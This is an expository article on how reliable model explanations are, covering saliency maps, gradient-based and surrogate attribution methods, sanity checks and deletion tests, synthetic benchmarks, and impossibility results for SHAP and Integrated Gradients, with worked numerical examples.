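# How robust are model explanations, and how can their reliability be bounded?

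## What saliency maps and surrogate explainers compute

An explainer is an algorithm that takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and returns an explanation of the model's output for that input. Explainers exist mainly because of neural networks. A network that labels chest X-rays has millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why it labeled one image "pneumonia" and the next "normal". If an explainer shows which part of the image drove the label, a doctor can at least compare that with her own reading, and a developer can use it to look for faults.

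Most explainers return a feature attribution, which scores each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its importance to the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap. Surrogate explainers fit a much simpler model to approximate the original on inputs close to the one being explained, then take the scores from the simpler model.

Any of these explanations can change considerably while the prediction stays the same, and two explainers can give different explanations of the same prediction. Some of the differences between explainers are errors and others come only from different definitions, so this section starts with the definitions.

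### Class scores and attributions

Given an image $x$, a classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and outputs the class with the highest score. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax, but explainers often use the score before this step. For a fixed class, the model is a function $f$ from $d$ input features to one number, and a feature attribution is a list of $d$ scores, $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$, one per feature.

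Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that infinitely many lists of scores could account for a prediction, because there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction. Designers of explainers therefore add conditions. A common one is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image.

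*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1 when both features change, but stays at 0 when only one does. This leaves open how much credit each feature should get for the increase.

### Gradients and paths

The plain gradient is the oldest and cheapest answer:

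$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score measures sensitivity, or how fast the class score moves when pixel $i$ changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for single images. In the two-feature example, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so both scores are 1. They add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1, because each score is a rate of change rather than a share of the increase.

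Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took a correctly classified image and moved it gradually towards a copy with so little added noise that a person could not tell the two apart. The gradient at a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

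Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the cleanest maps, and averaging more than 50 noisy copies changed little. The maps were judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with. For $x_1 x_2$, the noise cancels out on average, so the scores remain 1 and 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so the steadier map describes a slightly different function from the original model.

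Gradients have another weakness, which averaging over a small neighbourhood need not cure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output that depends on it entirely. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

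$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Completeness holds by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the product example, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where both partial derivatives equal $\alpha$. The integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so each feature gets 0.5.

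With the baseline at $(1, 0)$, the same formula gives 0 and 1 because only $x_2$ changes along the path, even though the model and the prediction are the same as before. A curved path between the same endpoints can also divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of conditions that do uniquely identify the method within a class of attribution methods.

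### Working backward through the network

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the output and hands it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the total stay the same at every layer. The output neuron begins with relevance $f(x)$. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ then passes to each neuron $i$ that feeds it the amount

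$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_h z_{hk}} \, R_k$$

where $z_{ik}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to $k$ (its activation times the connecting weight). If two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 6, they receive 4 and 2. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the amounts explode, so a common variant adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to it.

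Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the conservation constraint allows several solutions. LRP also requires a network, so the function $x_1 x_2$ has no LRP scores until someone builds a network that computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs on every input can get different scores.

Grad-CAM stops earlier on the way back. A convolutional network slides filters over the image, and each filter $k$ in the last such layer leaves a grid of activations $A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per filter, then add up the weighted grids:

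$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class from the map. The map is coarse. In VGG, a standard network of the time, it has 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it over the full image. A blob on a scan therefore looks smooth partly because the map was enlarged.

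### Surrogates and subsets

LIME treats the model as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut an image into patches of similar pixels. LIME then greys out random selections of patches, runs the model on each altered image, weights each result by how close the altered image is to the original, and fits a linear model to the lot:

$$\min_g \; \sum_m \pi(m) \, \big[f(x_m) - g(m)\big]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(m) = \exp\!\big(-D(x, x_m)^2 / w^2\big)$$

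In this formula, $m$ records which patches are on or off, $x_m$ is the altered image, $D$ is a distance, and $w$ sets how large a distance still counts as close. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of patches in the explanation small. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. For text, words take the place of patches.

For the product example, if we fit LIME's linear model with an intercept and no penalty, using each of the four on/off patterns once and 0 for "off", each feature gets a score of $1/(1+r)$. Here $r = \exp(-1/w^2)$ is the factor by which a pattern's weight shrinks for every feature switched off, and $w$ is the neighbourhood width. A wide neighbourhood ($r$ near 1) gives scores near 0.5, and a narrow one gives scores near 1. Changing the width alone can therefore move the explanation from the Integrated Gradients answer to the plain gradient's.

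SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

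The bracket is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are in place. The fraction is the chance that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. The two features in $x_1 x_2$ can come in two orders. In each, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each feature averages 0.5. This calculation sets an absent feature to its baseline value. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, instead averages the model's output over the values an absent feature might take given the known ones, though in practice implementations often treat the features as independent.

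The sum runs over all subsets of features, so exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, samples subsets instead. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it has no penalty, uses one particular weighting and includes every subset. Kernel SHAP is therefore also a surrogate explainer, and differs from LIME mainly in its weights.

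| Explainer | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 and 1 | Rate of change of the output near $(1, 1)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | Share of the rise along the straight line |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(1, 0)$ | 0 and 1 | Share of the rise when only $x_2$ moves |
| SHAP, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | Average effect of adding the feature, over both orders |
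| LIME, "off" set to 0 | Equal, between 0.5 and 1 | Slope of a weighted linear fit |

Every row is correct, but the methods compute different quantities, and a user who sees only the heatmap cannot tell which one it shows. Integrated Gradients and SHAP match here, but they can differ. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, acknowledged that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

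### Faithfulness, human alignment and stability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. A faithful explanation can look wrong if the model relies on irrelevant features. In the standard example, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different collections, as other groups had done. The saliency maps frequently highlighted the laterality markers, small marks that show which side of the patient is which and have no diagnostic value. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with them, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This showed that the maps had correctly identified a flaw in the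 model.

Newer systems behave similarly. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) edited real X-rays to add a single finding, and every model they tested also changed its predictions for other diseases. When they examined one model with saliency maps, the maps highlighted the added finding, not the area where the predicted disease would appear.

An explanation that faithfully shows a model's bad reasoning is often useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students with machine-learning training, 10 trusted it after seeing only its predictions, and 3 did after seeing LIME's explanations.

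Human alignment is how well an explanation matches what people marked as relevant. For images, the usual reference is an annotation mask, the region that an expert outlined as showing the disease or object, and one simple measure is the share of the total attribution that falls inside it. The COVID-19 maps that highlighted the markers would score badly on this measure. An explanation can also match human judgment without reflecting how the model reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to write similar ones, which can convince a reader but have no guaranteed connection to the model's decision. The paper uses "plausibility" for how convincing people find an explanation, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

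Researchers can measure explanations against masks, but they have no such reference for faithfulness because nobody observes a network's decision process directly. They instead use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

Stability is how little an explanation changes in response to a small change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, apply the idea to the input: similar inputs should get similar explanations. This can conflict with faithfulness. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split falls between 2.99 and 3.01 on one feature. Two otherwise identical inputs with those values go down different branches, where the tree probably uses different features.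 An explainer that gave both the same explanation would be stable but wrong. *ExSum* still lists stability as a virtue because people can hardly generalise from erratic explanations.

### What can move while the prediction stays put

Part of the variation comes from the explainer itself. LIME, SmoothGrad and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same input can differ, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users of LIME not to overlook that uncertainty. Explanations also depend on settings such as the baseline, the noise level and the width of the neighbourhood, which users often leave at their defaults.

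Explanations can also change when the input changes too little for a person to notice. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports that adding minimal white noise to an image visibly altered the explanations from popular explainers. LIME and SHAP were among the worst affected, even where the model was robust.

Finally, a saliency map depends on the model's weights. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) started with a network that detects a partly collapsed lung on X-rays. They trained one version further to move its Grad-CAM maps into the radiologists' masks, and another to move them out. Accuracy hardly differed, at 0.84 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the hottest point of the map fell inside the mask for 58 percent of the images in one version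 and 3 percent in the other.

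## Tests of whether an explanation depends on the model

Researchers have no correct saliency map to compare against, so they test faithfulness by changing the model or the image and checking whether the explanation or the prediction changes as it should. They randomize the model's weights, delete the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, or construct images in which they already know which parts a model has to use.

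A test is necessary for faithfulness if every faithful explainer passes it, and sufficient if only faithful explainers do. Failing a necessary test rules out faithfulness, but an explainer that passes may still be unfaithful unless the test is also sufficient.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

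1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue downward layer by layer until nothing the network learned remains.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 cumulative stages from the output layer to the input layer. It did the same to smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST). A variant of the test randomised a single layer and left the others intact. The main measure of similarity between the original saliency map and the map after randomisation was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are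 unrelated. The paper also used SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of edges.

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same as with the true diagnoses, it does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

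The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces sharp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, neither method's map changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

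Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores also showed this similarity. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer who sees only each pixel's brightness would miss that evidence for and against the class had been mixed up. The shape persists because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between input and baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always shows up as a digit.

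### Why the failing maps resemble edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no model at all. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked strikingly like its output. Adebayo and colleagues traced such edges to the convolutional structure of the network, using a network with one filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. For a single row of pixels and a filter with weights $w_{-1}, w_0, w_1$, the gradient at pixel $i$ is

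$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} a_{i-k} \, w_k$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if the filter gives a positive result at position $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the filter has arbitrary weights $(-1, 0.5, 1)$ and the pixels in a row are all 5, then all 1. Around the drop, the pixels 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 get gradients of 0.5, 1.5, 1, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Every pixel further away gets 0.5, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

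In this small network, the plain gradient also traces edges. The argument explains where the edges come from, but not why Guided Backpropagation preserves them in a deep network while the plain gradient does not. To explain that difference, Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found, consistent with this account, that every explainer that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to random weights.

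Sarpong and Commey consider both tests necessary but not sufficient, because an explainer can pass them and still be uninformative. For example, a program that seeds random noise with the network's weights would draw a different map for every network and pass both tests without explaining anything.

### Whether the verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a faithful explainer can also fail the weight test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit, as a trained one does. Correct maps of the two networks would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem with ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, where most pictures show one centred object.

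In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks. If $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ and a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model, the effect of the model on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big] \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

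The original test uses only the ordinary task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere specific:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell halved digits from whole ones. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99 percent accuracy, and the maps highlighted the digit for one and the added shape for the other.
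- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to label the pair by the espresso. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of networks without this training covered both.

Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient throughout. The evidence is limited to example maps for two explainers, judged by eye, but it refutes the idea that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether. The result is less helpful for ordinary photographs, where the maps of a trained network and a random one may still look the same. A faithful explanation must still depend on the weights, but it need not change visibly on one particular dataset. Yona and Greenfeld add that dependence on the weights may be too weak a condition to be useful, since both explainers pass when the tasks are chosen carefully, and the test then gives no reason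 to prefer either.

### Newer uses of the weight test

The result of the weight test also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists the test as a measure of fidelity and allows any suitable similarity metric. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), full randomisation reduced the overlap between the top tenth of patches in an image classifier's built-in explanation and those in the original to 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the two explanations still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps $(10, 11)$ and $(11, 10)$ rank their two pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

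In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) found that one of their own explainers, SplitLRP, was even less sensitive to randomisation. SplitLRP splits a trained network into two networks without negative weights, whose difference is the original output, and applies LRP to the pair. When they randomised the last three layers of VGG16, the SplitLRP maps barely changed. The rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99. Only SSIM, at 0.45 to 0.56, showed a difference. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the missing negative weights, which let values grow so large that the last layers hardly affect the map. Two other explainers that use the same split but correct for this growth changed more than all the standard explainers in the comparison.

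The last layers of a classifier turn detected features into a choice of class. A map that barely depends on these layers may still find the object, but it can hardly explain why the network chose that class over another. Zimmermann and Loho treat the test as a complementary diagnostic because *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises objections to randomising from the top down.

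*GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test beyond photographs, to the weather-forecasting model Aurora. It found that the maps from Integrated Gradients and two other explainers became nearly constant when all the weights were random. The paper treats the test as a check on the software and notes that passing it does not establish scientific validity.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The weight test can show that a map depends on the model, but not that it highlights the right pixels. A deletion test checks this by removing pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and recording the class probability after each step. Removed pixels are usually painted grey or another neutral colour. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that matter, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so the probability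 should rise quickly if the map is right.

Suppose an image has four patches, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, and explanation B ranks the patches in the opposite order to explanation A:

| Patches removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, explanation A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deletion, explanation B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
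| Insertion, explanation A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Insertion, explanation B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A common summary of the deletion curve is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image and $L$ steps, with $x^{(k)}$ as the image after $k$ deletions, it is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Explanation A scores $(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.54$ and explanation B scores 0.35, so A wins.

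A photograph full of grey pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image has become strange rather than because the model has lost its evidence. The curve cannot separate these two causes. Zimmermann and Loho's results on VGG16 suggest that this matters in practice. They deleted up to 20 percent of the pixels and measured the area of the drop in the class score. A random map scored 1.59, better than occlusion (1.22), an explainer that covers parts of the image and records the effect, and better than even the exact outline of the object (1.05). This is probably because random deletions scatter grey specks over the whole picture, which disturbs a network more than one missing region does.

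An explanation can score highly on a deletion test without being faithful to the model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that optimised the deletion order directly. The resulting orders produced large drops in the prediction but did not reflect how the model behaves.

An explanation can also be accurate without scoring high. The plain gradient can be exactly right about the effect of tiny changes while ranking pixels badly for removal. The test is fair to an explainer designed to rank features by the effect of removing them, provided the altered images stay realistic. DeGrave and colleagues came close to meeting that condition when they swapped laterality markers between X-rays, since each edited image still contained a real marker.

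### How reliable the scores are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the deletion scores themselves. Their approach comes from psychology, where a test must give consistent results before anyone asks whether it measures the right thing. They took one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four explainers and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images.

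The ranking of explanation methods depended on details of the deletion test. The gradient multiplied by the input came first when deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour of the dataset, but SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. Another version of the test deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a good explanation should make the probability fall slowly. This reversed the ranking, and the edge detector, which does not use the model, came out among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over those removes little information.

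The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. An explainer with the best average score may therefore do badly on the image a doctor is looking at.

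Different metrics also disagreed with each other. One alternative to AOPC changes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's score with the change in output. Both metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, but the correlation between them ranged from 0.00 for SHAP maps to 0.34 for gradient maps. These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Consistency is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient, since a metric can be consistently wrong.

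*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) tests whether a prediction and its explanation are sensitive to the same parts of an image. Tan's program masks random parts of the image thousands of times and records how much each mask changes the prediction and the explanation. The explanation scores well if both change most when the same parts are masked. Tan does the same with groups of weights, which makes the weight test more gradual.

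The results again depend heavily on the dataset. LRP scored 0.61 for image parts on MNIST but −0.01 on CIFAR-10, no better than a random explanation. For weights, Guided Backpropagation was among the best explainers on MNIST, at 0.29, but fell to nearly zero on CIFAR-10. Tan acknowledges that masked images are still unlike the training data. A high score is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a faithful explanation, because a model can switch from one piece of evidence to another without becoming less confident. A faithful explanation should then change even though the prediction does not.

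### Retraining on the altered images

Altered images may be unfamiliar to a model trained only on the originals. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by deleting the pixels an explainer scores highest from every image in the dataset, then training a new network on the altered images. A large drop in accuracy is supposed to mean that the explainer found the important pixels. By this standard, many popular explainers did no better than random deletion.

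Cai and colleagues argue that the test is mostly at fault. ROAR in effect requires an explainer to find everything in the image that could help with the task, but a faithful explainer only has to find what the model uses. If a network recognises a bird by its beak and ignores the equally distinctive tail, a new network can still learn from the tail after the beak is deleted.

Negative scores make this worse. Suppose fur is evidence for both "dog" and "cat" but stronger evidence for "cat". It may get a negative score in an explanation of "dog", so ROAR deletes it last, and the new network can still use it to recognise dogs. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature can raise a class's raw score but lower that class's probability after the softmax, because it raises other classes' scores more.

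To fix this, they keep the highest-scoring pixels, delete the rest, and check how much accuracy the network can recover. They fine-tune only the final layer of the original network, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the model under study unchanged. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR on three small datasets. Integrated Gradients consistently ranked first in the new tests.

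That ranking is weaker support for the test than it seems. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first, and they count the agreement as evidence for their test. They also fill deleted pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give it an advantage. However, the test does not always favour Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet, the method separated useful from useless pixels well for ResNet50, a convolutional network, but was close to random for Swin-T, a transformer.

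Passing either version of the test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, because the retrained network is no longer the one the explanation was about. An explainer can also be faithful without passing ROAR, since a faithful explainer fails whenever the model ignores useful information. The version that keeps pixels avoids this error, but the retrained network may still adapt to the remaining pixels in ways the original never did.

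### Images with a known answer

The remaining option is to create data in which the features that determine the class are known. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels and trained networks to classify the images by these shapes. Because they knew where the shapes were, they could measure how much of an explanation fell on the shapes. They compared 16 explainers on four kinds of problem, from a simple one with the shapes in fixed positions to one in which the shapes' position and rotation varied.

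No explainer was best overall. When the shapes moved and the background noise was smooth, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the explainers. Networks that solved the same problem about equally well could produce very different explanations.

Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the correct label. Their results therefore don't directly test faithfulness, because a model can have good reasons to use other pixels. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus noise and a neighbour contains only the same noise. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. The second pixel is unrelated to the label, so any credit given to it counts as an error on the benchmark, even though a faithful explanation should show that the model uses it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Smooth backgrounds create many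 suppressor variables, and explainers mostly scored worse on those backgrounds than on unsmoothed noise.

A model may also rely on only part of a planted shape, so one of Clark and colleagues' metrics does not penalise an explanation for leaving out some of the shape. Researchers who plant a signal know what the model could use, but they need further checks to establish what it does use.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds* (2023), test more directly whether an explanation reflects the model. They rendered 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To measure how important a part is to a trained network, they removed it and recorded how far the score for the species fell. Because the training set included birds with missing parts, this avoids the main flaw of ordinary deletion tests, which is that the altered images are unlike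 those the network was trained on.

In a test of 24 combinations of model and explanation method, many explanations found the relevant areas, but all were weak at ranking the parts by their actual effect. The methods' relative performance also changed from one network to another, so a good result with one architecture doesn't reliably predict a good result with another.

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing just one changes little, so both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each part acts separately, which need not be true of a real network. An explainer such as SHAP, which divides credit between parts differently, may score lower because it uses another definition of importance.

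When the known answer is what the model actually uses, a faithful explainer must find it. A method that cannot explain a network trained on cartoon birds is unlikely to do better on chest X-rays. But even a method that passes this test may fail on real images, because they contain overlapping objects, redundant evidence and shortcuts that nobody planted. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on natural images.

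## What SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores cannot show

A doctor who sees a large positive SHAP score for blood pressure in a risk prediction will probably conclude that the model would predict a lower risk if the patient's blood pressure were lower. But the score compares this patient with a baseline, not with a similar patient whose blood pressure is slightly lower. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can be no better than guessing for such conclusions.

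### Completeness and linearity

The proof uses two properties that designers of explainers chose deliberately. The first is completeness, here with a whole distribution of reference inputs $X'$ as the baseline, such as the training data:

$$\sum_{j} a_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$$

The second is linearity, which applies to models that simply add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. Feature $j$ must then get the score that the method would give it if $f_j$ were the whole model. Completeness fixes that score, because a model with one feature has nothing else to share the total with:

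$$a_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X'_j)]$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so they agree on additive models whenever they use the same baseline. The formula contains the value of $f_j$ at the input and its average over the baseline, but not its slope at the input. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the plain gradient is not complete.

### A score with the wrong sign

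The sign of a feature's score does not show whether raising that feature would raise or lower the output. For example, the model $f(x) = 2x^2 - x$ has a single feature and outputs 1 at $x = 1$. If the baseline is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, its mean is 0 and its mean square is 0.75, so the model's average output over the baseline is $2 \times 0.75 - 0 = 1.5$. The score is therefore $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. However, the slope at $x = 1$ is $4x - 1 = 3$, so raising $x$ slightly would raise the output.

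That reader cannot correct for the error by always reversing the sign, because the straight line $1.5 - x/2$ has the same score and slopes the other way:

| Model | Output at $x = 1$ | Average over the baseline | Score | Slope at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x^2 - x$ | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1.32 |
| $1.5 - x/2$ | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 |

The score is correct in both rows, but it shows only that the output at $x = 1$ is half a unit below average. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting baselines and other choices behind an attribution. This would help a reader interpret the −0.5, but not tell the two models apart, because the baseline, prediction and score are the same for both.

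### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test so that their analysis covers every way of reading the scores. The user must choose between two descriptions of the model's behavior near the input, for example that the output rises or that it falls when she raises a feature by up to $\delta$. She sees only the scores and can apply any rule to them. Her sensitivity is the probability that she answers "rises" when the output rises, and her specificity is the probability that she answers "falls" when it falls. Each is calculated for the model in the class on which her rule does worst.

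A user who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any other guessing rate also gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem is that for a complete and linear method and a rich enough class of models, no rule beats this:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

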